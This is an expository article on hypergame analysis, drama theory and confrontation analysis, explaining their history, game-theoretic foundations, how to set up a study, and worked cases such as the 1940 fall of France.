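# Hypergames, drama theory and confrontation analysis as problem-structuring tools

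## What the three methods are and how they arose

Hypergame analysis, drama theory and confrontation analysis are three related ways of studying a dispute using a small model borrowed from game theory. Operational researchers, who apply models to practical decisions, developed them between the 1970s and the 2000s, mostly in Britain. The methods suit disputes in which the parties see the situation differently or do not believe what the others say they will do. They are meant to help people see their own options and difficulties, not to work out what perfectly rational players would do. This section first explains the ideas economists use to study rational players, because all three methods reuse them.

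### Games, preferences and equilibria

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties. An analyst specifies the players, the options open to each, and each player's preferences over the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how such interacting choices produce outcomes, and adds that perhaps none of the players intended them.

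The preferences need only be ordinal, which means that each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst. In the tables below, 4 marks a player's best outcome and 1 the worst. The numbers show only this order, so an outcome ranked 4 is not necessarily twice as good as one ranked 2, and Row's numbers cannot be compared with Column's to tell which player is more satisfied. Rankings are useful in practice because most people can say which of two outcomes they prefer, but few can say by how much.

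An equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In symbols, an outcome x consists of player i's choice xᵢ and everyone else's choices x₋ᵢ. It is an equilibrium if no player i has another choice yᵢ such that i prefers (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) to (xᵢ, x₋ᵢ). Three two-player games, with two options per player, show how equilibria can differ from game to game. Each cell gives Row's rank first and Column's second, with equilibria in bold.

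In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by informing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | **2, 2** |

Row and Column each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get an outcome they rank below mutual silence.

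In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone.

| Stag hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

The game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the same one. Neither is tempted to cheat, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up may hunt hares to be safe.

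In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | **2, 4** |
| Row drives on | **4, 2** | 1, 1 |

Chicken also has two equilibria, but each driver wants a different one. If both hold out for the one they like, they crash.

This reading of the tables assumes that both players know what is in them. Game theorists usually assume something stronger, that the game is common knowledge: each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that too, and so on. The stag hunt shows why the extra layers matter. Suppose that both hunters rank the stag first, and each knows this about the other. But Row suspects that Column thinks Row prefers hares, and Column suspects the same of Row. Each therefore expects the other to hunt hares and does the same,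 so they miss the stag even though each knows what the other wants.

Many real disputes fail this test, and the three methods deal with this in different ways. In hypergame analysis, the analyst writes down a separate game for each player, as that player sees it, and works out what happens when the players act on these different games. Drama theory is concerned with how the game itself changes while the parties, called characters, argue, threaten and promise before anyone acts. A character may find that nobody believes its threat, and may then change what it wants or think of an option nobody had listed. Confrontation analysis is the technique for applying drama theory. The analyst sets out what each character demands and what it says it will do, then identifies which precisely defined difficulties, called dilemmas, each character faces as a result.

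### Structuring a problem before solving it

People who use these models in this spirit are practising a problem structuring method, which uses a simple, visible model to help people agree on what the problem is before anyone tries to solve it. The label came into use in the 1980s, mainly through Jonathan Rosenhead's collection *Rational Analysis for a Problematic World* (1989), which included a chapter on Nigel Howard's early work. Other problem structuring methods, such as soft systems methodology, have nothing to do with games. All these methods assume that the people involved do not agree on what the problem is, so the model has to be plain enough for all of them to challenge. Confrontation analysts differ in that they normally work for one party and keep the model from the others.

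Suppose a manufacturer and its only supplier are each threatening to walk away from a contract, and an analyst recognises the game of chicken. An analyst who wants to predict the result finds two equilibria and can't tell which will occur. One who wants to prescribe might tell the manufacturer to commit itself first and in public, which is poor advice if the supplier's consultant is recommending the same thing. In the "soft" use of the game, the analyst uses the payoff table to start a discussion with the manufacturer's managers. The analyst might ask whether losing the supplier would really be worse than paying the higher price, whether the supplier thinks so, whether a shorter contract could break the deadlock, and whether the supplier's bank belongs in the model. The managers' answers may change the model so much that the game is no longer chicken, and that change counts as a result.

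It also makes the methods harder to test. Events can refute a prediction, but managers may find a session helpful for many reasons other than the method itself.

Game theorists had shown little interest in work of this sort. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that most conflicts are really bargaining situations, in which opponents also share interests, and hoped that game theory might turn towards such practical matters. In a preface to the 1980 edition he judged that hope mistaken, because game theorists had tended to stay "at the mathematical frontier". He named Howard Raiffa, Martin Shubik and Nigel Howard among the notable exceptions. Practitioners had not taken up game theory much either. Schelling recalled an editor who made him cut a few two-by-two tables from an article on arms control because they might intimidate readers.

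The same preface gives a good example of the value of soft use, in this case from recognising what kind of game a conflict is. John Strachey, who had been a defence minister in Britain's Labour government, told Schelling how much the book had done for his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had helped, but it was the basic point that a single conflict can combine opposed and common interests inseparably, which Strachey had not grasped before.

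### Metagames and the quarrel over rationality

Nigel Howard, the central figure in this history, began metagame theory through policy work at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s, where the Management Science Center was writing reports on the escalation of conflict for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A metagame is the game that would exist if one player chose after the others, knowing their choices. The construction can be repeated, so that another player responds to that player's way of responding.

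It gives a surprising result for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Column chooses a policy instead of a single move: always cooperate, always defect, match whatever Row does, or do the opposite. This alone does not change the outcome, because if Row cooperates with a Column who matches, Column gains by switching to "always defect". Suppose Row then responds to Column's policy by cooperating if it is to match and defecting against the other three.

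| Column's policy | Row's response | Column's resulting move | Ranks (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 4, 1 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 2, 2 |
| Match Row | Cooperate | Cooperate | **3, 3** |
| Do the opposite of Row | Defect | Cooperate | 4, 1 |

Column does best by matching Row's choice. If Column matches, Row gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so Row has no reason to change either. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium two levels above the original game.

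In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), Howard used this construction to attack the idea of rational choice. He took rationality to mean only choosing the alternative one prefers, and identified three ways in which it breaks down. A small game illustrates each one, and Howard (1994) later drew the three games side by side in *Drama Theory and Its Relation to Game Theory. Part 2*.

- It may be impossible for both parties to be objectively rational. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, one of them would have done better with the other side up.
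- Both parties may be better off if they are irrational. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- To be rational is usually to be a sucker. In chicken, a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve, and who responds sensibly, settles for second-worst while the reckless one collects the prize.

John Harsanyi, one of the leading game theorists of the time, strongly criticized the book in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (Harsanyi, 1973), a review of the same title in the *American Political Science Review*. Howard disputed Harsanyi's mathematics the same year in *Comment on a mathematical error in a review by Harsanyi* (Howard, 1973), and the two exchanged two more rounds of letters in the *Review* during 1974.

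The underlying dispute was over whether metagames had solved the prisoner's dilemma. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that they had not. If one player persuades the other to cooperate, whether by metagame reasoning or by other means, the persuader does better still by defecting. Choosing whether to honour the reasoning or exploit it is then a new game with the same structure, so the paradox returns. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called the metagame solution "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it showed cooperation can be an equilibrium but did not prescribe it.

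That reply is a large concession to Robinson, who was right that two prisoners in separate cells cannot observe each other's policies, and that a prisoner cannot use the table of policies to decide what to do tonight. The account makes more sense for parties who can watch and answer one another over months of talks, like those Howard was advising. Some theorists were eventually persuaded. J. V. Howard (1988), a different writer, recorded that Anatol Rapoport, who had earlier proposed his own resolution of the dilemma, later supported the metagame one. But Nigel Howard and mainstream game theory drifted apart from then on.

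This work produced a practical method, metagame analysis, which uses a procedure called the analysis of options. The analyst lists each party's yes/no options, and each combination of yeses and noes describes an outcome. For an outcome of interest, the analyst looks for improvements, meaning changes that some party or group could make on its own and would prefer. The analyst then looks for sanctions, which are responses by the others that would leave at least one of the movers no better off. The outcome is stable if a credible sanction deters each credible improvement. Howard and two colleagues had applied the procedure to a community conflict by 1971. The method's weakness is the number of combinations it produces. Ten yes/no options give 1,024, and analysts soon needed software.

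Metagame analysis had a deeper problem with chicken. Bryant (2021), in *From Game Theory to Drama Theory*, credits metagames with overcoming the paradoxes of coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma, but not the difficulties that arise when players try to make others give way. The tables show why. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sanction against a defector is to defect in return, which the injured player would want to do anyway, since 2 beats 1. In chicken, the sanction against a driver who refuses to swerve is to drive on as well, which lowers the payoff of whoever carries it out from 2 to 1. The threat would work if the other driver believed it, but the other driver has good reason not to. One group of Howard's successors, including Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, discounted such unwilling threats and went on looking for stable outcomes. Howard thought that people in real disputes spend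 most of their effort on these threats.

### Hypergames, drama theory and after

Before Howard had worked that thought out, Peter Bennett questioned a different assumption, that all the players see the same game. In 1977 he introduced the hypergame, a set of games, one for each player, for situations in which the players misperceive one another. A move that looks mad to an opponent can be sensible in the game the mover believes is being played. Harsanyi had already given game theorists a way to treat uncertainty, in which players assign probabilities to what they do not know about each other. Bennett allowed players to be wrong, even to the point of never having imagined an option that the other side was about to use. By 1980 Bennett and several collaborators had built hypergames of the fall of France in 1940, the oil shipping business and football hooliganism.

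Howard, meanwhile, had come to think that game theory lacked an account of emotion. He argued in 1987 that emotion between people makes unwilling threats and promises credible. A furious driver, for example, may really prefer crashing to giving way, or at least appear to, which makes his threat believable. By 1990 Howard was calling the result "soft" game theory, in which players' preferences can change. Late in 1991 he wrote a manifesto with Jim Bryant, Morris Bradley and Bennett, the inventor of hypergames, who thus also helped to found drama theory. In the five-page *Manifesto for a Theory of Drama and Irrational Choice* (Howard, Bennett and colleagues, 1993), they conceded that no critic of rational choice had offered an equally powerful deductive system, and proposed to supply one by viewing situations as dramas. The applications under way ranged from quality culture in organisations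 to possible new world orders.

The mathematics followed in a two-part article. In *Drama theory and its relation to game theory. Part 1*, Howard (1994) broke with game theory by arguing that actors change their preferences and perceived opportunities under the pressure of negotiating before they act. In the second part, he counted a dispute as resolved only if all the characters propose the same outcome and no group, from a single character to all of them together, can move from it to a different result without at least one member losing. He called such an outcome a strict, strong equilibrium.

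The stag hunt has one outcome that meets that standard, the joint hunt, so the hunters need only settle on it and believe each other. Chicken has two, and each driver prefers a different one. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because either prisoner would abandon mutual silence on his own, and both would abandon mutual defection together. The prisoners therefore cannot reach full resolution unless the preferences, the options or the players change. That conclusion is a deduction, but Howard presented as a hypothesis the further claim that people who run into these paradoxes feel emotions that push them to make such changes.

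Confrontation analysis turned the theory into a working technique. At the beginning of 1997, Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency commissioned research on how it might apply to peace support operations, and Howard expanded the results into a book for a US Department of Defense research programme, *Confrontation Analysis* (1999). The book uses "confrontation" to mean a contest that one side wins by getting others to comply, if possible without violence. Howard and his colleagues had also reduced the number of outcomes to study. Instead of examining every combination of options, they kept only each character's position, meaning what it says that it and the others should do, and the threatened future, meaning the outcome if all of them carry out their stated intentions while they still disagree. With three characters and ten options, that leaves four outcomes instead of 1,024.

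Writers sometimes use the names interchangeably. *The Confrontation Analysis Handbook* (2018), for example, treats "drama theory" and "dilemma analysis" as other names for confrontation analysis. According to its publisher's description, the method fell into obscurity before being developed further in the defence sector.

The last large change to drama theory came out of a debate in mid-2007 on an internet forum that Howard had set up. Software for confrontation analysis, first sold in 2005, let users put a question mark against any promise or threat that another character doubted, and forum members were debating whether a character can doubt its own intentions. Until then, analysts had found dilemmas by comparing the characters' preferences. Howard now defined dilemmas by the doubts that characters express about one another, which an observer can hear directly. Bryant, in *Drama Theory*,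 calls this perhaps the most significant change in the theory's development and says it made the theory simpler and analytically more powerful. Practitioners call the earlier version DT1 and the later one DT2. Most of the published case studies from the theory's first two decades use DT1, and applying the two versions to the same dispute does not always yield the same dilemmas.

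## Setting up a study: the client, the cast and the choice of method

In every version of drama theory, the dilemmas an analyst finds depend on decisions made before drawing a table. The analyst must decide who the client is, which parties belong in the model, what each party could do, and whether the dispute calls for a hypergame, a confrontation analysis or an ordinary game. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later because a table with the wrong parties looks as tidy as one with the right ones.

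### Whom the study serves

The client is usually one of the parties. *From Game Theory to Drama Theory* presents drama theory as a way for a party to inform its own decisions, and Bennett and Tait (1993), in *INTERACT*, assumed much the same when they described software for building game-based models in real time with a client. They noted that working with one side gives the analyst good access to that side's aims and beliefs but leaves the entries for everyone else as guesswork. The models also cannot represent an unknown, so if nobody knows whether a rival would accept a lower price, the analyst has to enter a definite assumption and then try the opposite one. The client may also be several people who disagree about what is going on. The analyst can model each of their views, but should keep the discussion on how to deal with the outside parties.

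Bryant and Howard (2007) state in *Achieving strategy coherence* that the parties to a dispute cannot share a confrontation model. Suppose the manufacturer and its only supplier are each threatening to walk away from their contract. The manufacturer's analyst needs to know whether the manufacturer would really do so. If it would not, and the supplier sees this in the model, the supplier will stop believing the threat. The manufacturer could show the supplier an edited model in which the threat is real, but the supplier would have good reason to treat it as another negotiating move. In 1999 Howard expressed the general point as a theorem that nobody should ever believe anybody, because speakers want to be believed whether or not they are telling the truth.

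The rule is easier to defend for DT1 than for DT2. The preferences in a DT1 model are what a bluffer has to hide, while a DT2 table contains only what the parties have already conveyed to each other, so it reveals much less. The client's private view of its own threats and its plan for the next meeting still have to stay secret. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about the method, since practitioners have published few cases and disguised most of those.

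A mediator can still use a confrontation model privately, to decide what questions to ask. Suppose the supplier promises to hold its price for two years if the manufacturer signs now. The supplier will say it means this if asked, so the mediator asks the manufacturer whether it believes the promise. If it does not, the supplier has to convince it, perhaps by accepting a penalty clause. The same approach works for threats. By 2010 practitioners had tried this informally but had published no accounts of it, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

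Outsiders may want a study too. *INTERACT* (Bennett, Tait and MacDonagh, 1994), a later account of the same software, gives the example of a company deciding whether to invest in a region where others are in dispute. Scholars have also analysed disputes after the fact, usually from public documents. Such a study can show why a move that looked senseless made sense to the people who made it. It can't go much further than identifying the dilemmas, because what the parties did next often depended on options they invented under pressure, and no table built beforehand would contain those. The scholar also knows the outcome, and can easily pick the options that make it look inevitable. One safeguard is to build the model only from documents written before the outcome.

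### The cast list

The characters in a confrontation decide among themselves who matters, and an analyst has to work out whom they have included. It is best to start wider than the final model. In a method called preliminary problem structuring, which came out of work on hypergames, the analyst draws a box for each party and joins the boxes with a differently coloured line for each dispute. Bennett and colleagues demonstrated it on the quarrel between Russia and Ukraine over the Soviet Black Sea Fleet. They worked only from newspaper reports and made no strong claims for the result. Their diagram contained these disputes:

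| Dispute | Parties |
|---|---|
| The Black Sea Fleet | Russia, Ukraine, the joint high command of the former Soviet republics, the forces serving in Ukraine |
| Nuclear weapons | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan |
| Crimea | Russia, Ukraine |
| Membership of the European Community | Ukraine, the European Community |

The diagram shows how a party's policy in one dispute is likely to depend on its stake in another. For example, Ukraine might make concessions over ships to improve its standing with the European Community. The analyst then picks one dispute and one party's view of it. Bennett and colleagues chose Ukraine's view of the dispute over the fleet.

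Their model shows how much the cast can matter. They first left the high command's choices blank. All sides preferred splitting the fleet to the existing deadlock, but Russia could do better still by breaking that compromise and sailing the ships away. Only the forces in Ukraine could stop this, by disobeying orders, but that would mean a mutiny, which they did not want either. The analysts then let the high command choose as well, with the option of refusing to issue orders that would set off a mutiny. This gave Ukraine, the forces and the high command a second way to punish a Russian breach, which made the compromise look safer.

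The power-interest grid, a standard tool in business strategy, helps shorten a long list of parties. The analyst places each party according to how much power it has over the issue and how much it cares. Parties high on both belong in the cast. A powerful party with little interest, as the European Community may have been where warships were concerned, can stay out until somebody gives it a reason to join. Parties that care a great deal but have little formal power are riskier to leave out. The forces in Ukraine would probably fall into this group, yet a Russian order to sail had no effect unless they obeyed it. Both scores are guesses, so it is worth asking what would happen if each supposedly weak party refused to cooperate.

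Linked disputes can share a table or have one each. In his book for CCRP, a US defence research programme, Howard recommends putting two issues in the same table if the parties might trade one for the other, say ships for a concession over Crimea, because separate tables can't easily represent a swap. Separate tables are enough when settling one dispute would only change what the parties want or can do in the other.

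### Divided parties

An analyst who writes that a militia "intends" something treats many people as one. Howard's CCRP book gives a simplified example in which a UN commander has bombarded an ethnic militia until it signed an agreement to stop attacking villages and let people move freely. The commander has promised aid in return, but suspects that the militia will not allow free movement, because the villagers it drove out would come home. The leaders may mean to keep their word while their followers, local men who control the roadblocks, do not. Howard argues that an organisation's intentions result from confrontations between the factions inside it.

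He models the division with two tables. In the commander's table the militia remains one character, with a question mark against its promise to allow free movement. The second table covers a single roadblock, where a battalion commander faces the local militia. The commander's demands on the militia's leaders are far less credible unless officers at the roadblocks make matching demands. The second table also affects the advice. The battalion could clear the roadblock by force, but its commander's position is that the militia should remove it. Followers who agree to remove it will tell their leaders they are in favour, while those pushed aside by soldiers may urge their leaders to resist.

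Sometimes both sides are divided. In May 1993 the Bosnian Serb leaders, under threat of American air attack, signed the Vance–Owen plan for Bosnia subject to the approval of their parliament, which rejected it. The United States then failed to persuade its European allies to carry out the threat. Neither failure could have been predicted from a model with one Serb character and one Western character, and no doubts marked against either.

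But a model that split every party into its factions would be unusable. Howard treats the Serbs as one character at a meeting near Belgrade in September 1995, when the American negotiator Richard Holbrooke demanded that they withdraw their guns from around Sarajevo. Yet the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, had to persuade the Bosnian Serb general, Ratko Mladić, before they agreed. Howard argues that parties at the height of a confrontation reduce it to a few terms, in this case the guns and the NATO bombing. That fairly describes what the two sides said to each other, but an adviser judging whether Holbrooke's threat would work would also have needed the argument between Milošević and Mladić. A practical test for splitting a party is whether one of its factions has an option of its own that could wreck the deal, as the men at the roadblocks did.

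### Yes/no options

Each option must be something a party can choose to do on its own. The manufacturer's options can include "pay the higher price", but not "keep the supplier", because the supplier has a say in that, or "be reasonable", because nobody could tell whether the manufacturer had done it. A choice among four prices becomes four options, exactly one of which must be a yes. In his CCRP book, Howard requires every option needed to state the positions and the threatened future, and allows others that the parties have in mind. The UN commander's table, for example, includes bombarding the militia's headquarters again, although the commander is not currently threatening to do so.

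Every extra option doubles the number of outcomes, since each existing combination can now occur with or without it. With n options there are 2ⁿ outcomes. Five options give 32, and twenty, the most that the INTERACT software accepted, give 1,048,576. Ruling out impossible combinations helps a little. If four of ten options are alternative prices, they contribute 4 possibilities instead of 16, and the total falls from 1,024 to 256. Bennett and colleagues advise starting with no more than eight to ten options, because people lose track long before the software reaches its limit. Their first fleet model had four active options, giving 16 possible outcomes, of which they examined six.

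Confrontation analysts avoid the doubling by starting from the parties' positions and threatened fallbacks, as *Confrontation analysis as a diagnostic tool* (1998) explains. A dispute among m characters therefore needs only m + 1 columns, however many options there are. Howard saw no practical limit on the number of options in a table, but he also held that parties can be sure they understand each other only if their shared picture is very simple. He sometimes added a column for what would happen if everyone carried on as they were. A compromise that nobody has proposed appears in no column, so the analyst has to remember to look for one.

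A yes or no also leaves out the reasoning behind it. In *Floating ideas*, Huxham and Bennett (1985) tried recording that reasoning in cognitive maps, which are diagrams linking a person's ideas to the reasons for them and their consequences. They tested this on a single personal decision, which is not much to generalise from, but the exercise exposed some shortcomings in the game-based methods. Writing a note beside each option to explain why it is there takes less work than mapping and gives some of the same benefit.

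### Choosing a method

A hypergame is the right choice when the parties see the dispute differently. According to Bennett and colleagues, they may think different outcomes are possible, misread one another's preferences, or disagree about who is involved. If the supplier has secretly found another buyer, the manufacturer still believes the supplier would lose too much by leaving. The analyst has to model the game as each side sees it to find the mistake.

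Confrontation analysis fits parties who understand one another well enough but still disagree, or who agree but don't trust each other. Here the manufacturer and the supplier both know the alternatives, each has said what it wants, and each thinks the other is bluffing. Bryant describes drama theory as a way of modelling the conversations in which parties determine the game they must eventually play. Once they have settled on the game and stopped talking, an ordinary game model is enough. For example, if the manufacturer invites sealed bids under published rules, the bidders know the game and can't negotiate a different one. Howard accepted this division between the two methods and regarded fighting a war as essentially a matter for game theory.

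Deception makes the choice harder, because the shared picture in a confrontation analysis comes from what the parties convey to each other and can be false. Howard's CCRP book gives the example of the Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939. He judged from the positions of German and Soviet forces that by June 1941 each side was preparing a surprise attack on the other, though he granted that evidence of Soviet intentions was lacking. In their discussions, both sides still treated the pact as in force. An options board built from those discussions would show them in agreement, while a hypergame could include an attack that only one side knew was coming. A client who suspects deception may therefore need both methods.

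### The order of work and signs of a bad start

Bryant divides a confrontation analysis into four stages. In Regard, the analyst surveys the whole set of disputes and picks one to study, and in Represent, the analyst draws the options board. Review is for listing and assessing each character's dilemmas, and Rehearse is for exploring where the possible next moves would lead, sometimes using role-play. A hypergame study can follow much the same order, with a separate game for each player in place of the board. Analysts can move between the stages in any direction, so if a new party appears during Review, they go back to Regard.

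Going back is hard because people can't settle a dispute while the facts keep changing. Howard tells of an army chief of staff who locked two feuding politicians in a hotel room, with the phones cut off, until they reached agreement. But people can also hold on to an agreed picture for too long. Before the Allied landings at Arnhem in 1944, a reconnaissance pilot saw German heavy tanks where British paratroopers were due to drop. Senior staff ignored the report because they had put so much effort into agreeing on their plans.

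Other faults are present from the start. Bowen (1983), in *A Methodology for Problem-Formulation*, drew on long experience of operational research at Britain's Ministry of Defence to argue that the problems analysts study are often not relevant enough to the decisions their clients have to make. He warned against picking out a part of the problem because it suits a standard technique. In a study of a dispute, the warning signs include:

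- The client can't name a decision that the study might change.
- The cast contains only the parties the client has been complaining about.
- Some of the options need another party's consent.
- The other parties look stupid or wicked, and nobody has tried a version in which their behaviour makes sense.
- Only the analyst can explain the table.

Bowen pointed out that the people who own a problem may need no further analysis once they can see it clearly, so stopping early is not necessarily a bad sign.

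## Building and analysing a hypergame

A hypergame shows how players who understand the same situation differently can produce an outcome that none of them expected. Peter Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea in 1979 to the fall of France in 1940. Their case is still the best one to learn from, because one option missing from one side's view of the game explains the whole surprise.

### The formal definition

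In symbols, a hypergame H has a set of players N and a subjective game Gᵢ for each player i, meaning the game that player i believes it is in:

H = (N, G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ), where Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Nᵢ is the set of players that player i thinks are involved, Aᵢ lists the options i thinks each has, and Rᵢ records how i thinks each ranks the outcomes. A second subscript identifies one player, so Aᵢⱼ is i's view of j's options and Aⱼⱼ is j's view of its own options.

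Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, define misperception by comparing these views. Player i misperceives j's options if Aᵢⱼ differs from Aⱼⱼ, misperceives j's preferences if Rᵢⱼ differs from Rⱼⱼ, and misperceives the set of players if Nᵢ differs from N. The standard for i's view of j is therefore j's view of itself. That works well for preferences, but it leaves out players who are wrong about their own options, such as a supplier who thinks it can break a contract but would lose in court.

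A player's picture of the game may omit something real or include something that isn't there. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) calls these errors underperception and overperception. For example, a manufacturer underperceives its supplier's options if it doesn't know the supplier has found another buyer, and overperceives them if it fears a takeover bid the supplier could never finance.

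### Levels, and where to stop

In the simplest hypergames, every player assumes that its own view of the game is common knowledge. In more complex ones, players may realise that others see the game differently. Theorists sort hypergames into levels according to this awareness.

| Level | What the players realise | Games to write down for two players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All see the same game | 1 |
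| 1 | Views differ, but nobody realises it | 2 |
| 2 | At least one player realises that views differ | 4 |
| 3 | At least one player realises that another has realised it | 8 |

*HYPANT*, Brumley's (2003) thesis on software for hypergame analysis, gives the number of games as pⁿ for p players at level n. This number grows quickly. Three players at level three need 27 games, each with three preference orders, so the analyst must fill in 81 orders.

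The Normandy landings of 1944 show what a third level can add. In a model by Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel that Brumley reran, the Allies can land in Normandy or at Calais, and Germany can defend one or the other. Germany expects the landing at Calais. It also believes that the Allies think it is defending Normandy, so it thinks it has fooled them. The Allies know all this and land in Normandy. Two levels are enough to include Germany's belief that it has fooled the Allies, but a third is needed to include the Allies' knowledge of that belief.

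Fraser and Hipel thought it unnecessary to go beyond level three, and Trencsenyi and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom reason more than three levels deep. In practice, analysts usually have evidence for fewer levels, because few documents record what one government thought another thought about it. A sensible rule is to stop when another level would not change anyone's choice.

### The procedure

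1. Elicit each subjective game. For each player, list the parties, options and preference orders as that player sees them. Use a separate sheet for each player, and don't copy an option from one sheet to another without evidence that the second player knows about it.
2. Solve each game separately. Look for an equilibrium, or for an option that is best whatever the others do. A player who realises that the others see a different game will first solve their game and then choose its best reply.
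3. Combine the choices. Take from each game only the choice of the player whose game it is. The parties may describe the same event in different words, so the analyst may need to match up their outcomes first.
4. Compare the result with what each player expected. If it differs from what a player expected, or does not appear in that player's game at all, there is a strategic surprise.

### The fall of France

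In the spring of 1940, France had to decide where to put its mobile forces. The Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, protected its border with Germany, and the open country of Belgium lay to the north. Brumley encoded the hypergame with full preference orders, and his program found the same equilibria as Fraser and Hipel's 1984 reanalysis. The first table shows the game as France saw it. Each cell gives France's ranking of the outcome, then Germany's. Higher numbers are better, and the equilibrium is in bold.

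| France's game | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| France moves north | 2, 2 | **3, 3** |

In this game, Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does. France therefore expects a northern attack and moves north to meet it. If the Germans attacked the Maginot Line instead, France planned to bring the troops back south. Bennett and Dando thought the plan had no game-theoretic flaw, since it included a response to every attack France believed possible.

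The Ardennes forest lay between the Maginot Line and Belgium. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, the French regarded it as "impenetrable" and gave its approaches the lowest priority for defence. The Germans thought they could get through, so their game had a third column. This gives six outcomes, so the ranks now run from 6 to 1.

| Germany's game | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
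|---|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | 6, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 4 |
| France moves north | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 6 |

Germany also understood how France saw the situation, which makes this a level-two hypergame with four games. Three of them are identical: France's game, France's idea of Germany's game, and Germany's idea of France's game. Germany could therefore solve the first table just as France did and conclude that France would move north. The Ardennes attack gives Germany its best outcome against that move, ranked 6, while the other attacks give 3 and 2.

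France therefore moves north, and Germany attacks through the Ardennes. France expects its second-best outcome but gets one that isn't in its table. It is surprised only because the table has no column for an Ardennes attack. Without that option, Germany would have attacked in the north as France expected, so adding it to Germany's game changes the result even though France's reasoning stays the same.

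In the second table France has no safe choice, because moving north exposes it to the Ardennes attack and staying on the Maginot Line exposes it to the northern one. The model therefore doesn't support the conclusion that better intelligence would have saved France. A French staff that took the Ardennes seriously would have needed another option, such as keeping a strong reserve behind the forest, and neither table includes such an option.

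### Results that confirm a view and results that expose a mistake

France learned from the attack through the Ardennes that it had misjudged the game, but players don't always discover such mistakes from the outcome. Sasaki and Kijima give an example where Row believes the game is the prisoner's dilemma and Column believes it is chicken, with the ranks given in the earlier tables. Row defects, since defecting is always better in the prisoner's dilemma. Chicken has two equilibria, so Column may swerve or drive on.

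| What Column does | What Row makes of it | What Column makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves, expecting Row to drive on | A mystery, since Column should have defected | Just as expected |
| Drives on, expecting Row to swerve | Just as expected | A shock, since Row should have swerved |

Whichever happens, one player sees its view confirmed and the other learns that something is wrong. If Column swerves, neither player would want to change its move, but Row still cannot explain why Column swerved. Stable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the players understand each other.

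Writers on hypergames use similar names for different equilibria. Sasaki and Kijima call an outcome a hyper Nash equilibrium if each player's own choice belongs to some equilibrium of that player's game. Both results in the table meet this condition. Trencsenyi and colleagues use almost the same name for a stricter condition, that the whole outcome is an equilibrium in every player's game. Neither result meets this stricter condition, which is the only one of the two that ensures no player has reason to revise their view of the game.

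A player who sees a move it cannot explain may revise its beliefs about the other player. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, describe a rule by Bahman Gharesifard and Jorge Cortés called swap learning, in which a player reorders the preferences it attributes to the other player to fit what that player did. Suppose Row defects and sees Column cooperate. Row had thought that Column ranked this outcome at 1 and mutual defection at 2. If Row swaps the two, it correctly sees Column's preferences as those of a driver in chicken. But the rule ignores the other outcomes, so repeated swaps can produce inconsistent beliefs, and a deceptive opponent could exploit it.

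Players can keep a mistaken view of the game if nothing surprises them. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call a hypergame stable when its result gives the players no reason to update their views. A mistaken view can also produce its own evidence. In the hypergame of football hooliganism by Bennett and colleagues, authorities that expect violent fans take tougher measures, and fans treated as hooligans may start to behave like hooligans. Each bad match then makes another more likely. The analysts recommended tolerance because it gave both sides a chance to see that they were wrong.

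### Explaining decisions that look stupid

Bennett's other early case was a 1954 oil shipping dispute that nearly bankrupted the tanker fleet owner Aristotle Onassis. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, found that decisions that seem "stupid" in an ordinary game were rational once the model included what each party misunderstood and did not know.

This is useful but weaker evidence than it sounds, because an analyst who is free to choose what the parties believed can make almost any decision look rational.

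*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) describes a systematic search for subjective games that could explain players' choices. The analyst enters the options and payoffs of a two-player game and the choices the players made. A program generates the subjective games each player could have had in mind and keeps the combinations in which those choices make sense. The analyst can apply a strong test, in which the outcome must be an equilibrium in both players' games, or a weak one, in which each player's choice need only belong to an equilibrium of that player's own game. In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would make sense if the players cared about each other's results.

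An analyst can learn little from an outcome alone. If each player can rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game in any order without ties, there are 24 possible orders for each player and 576 possible games. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in 144 of them, or a quarter. The analyst can narrow the search for an explanation by constraining what the players could have believed, but the explanation is only as good as the evidence for those constraints. The search is more useful for checking a favoured explanation, because it finds other sets of beliefs that would have led to the same outcome.

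### Stability analysis and the graph model

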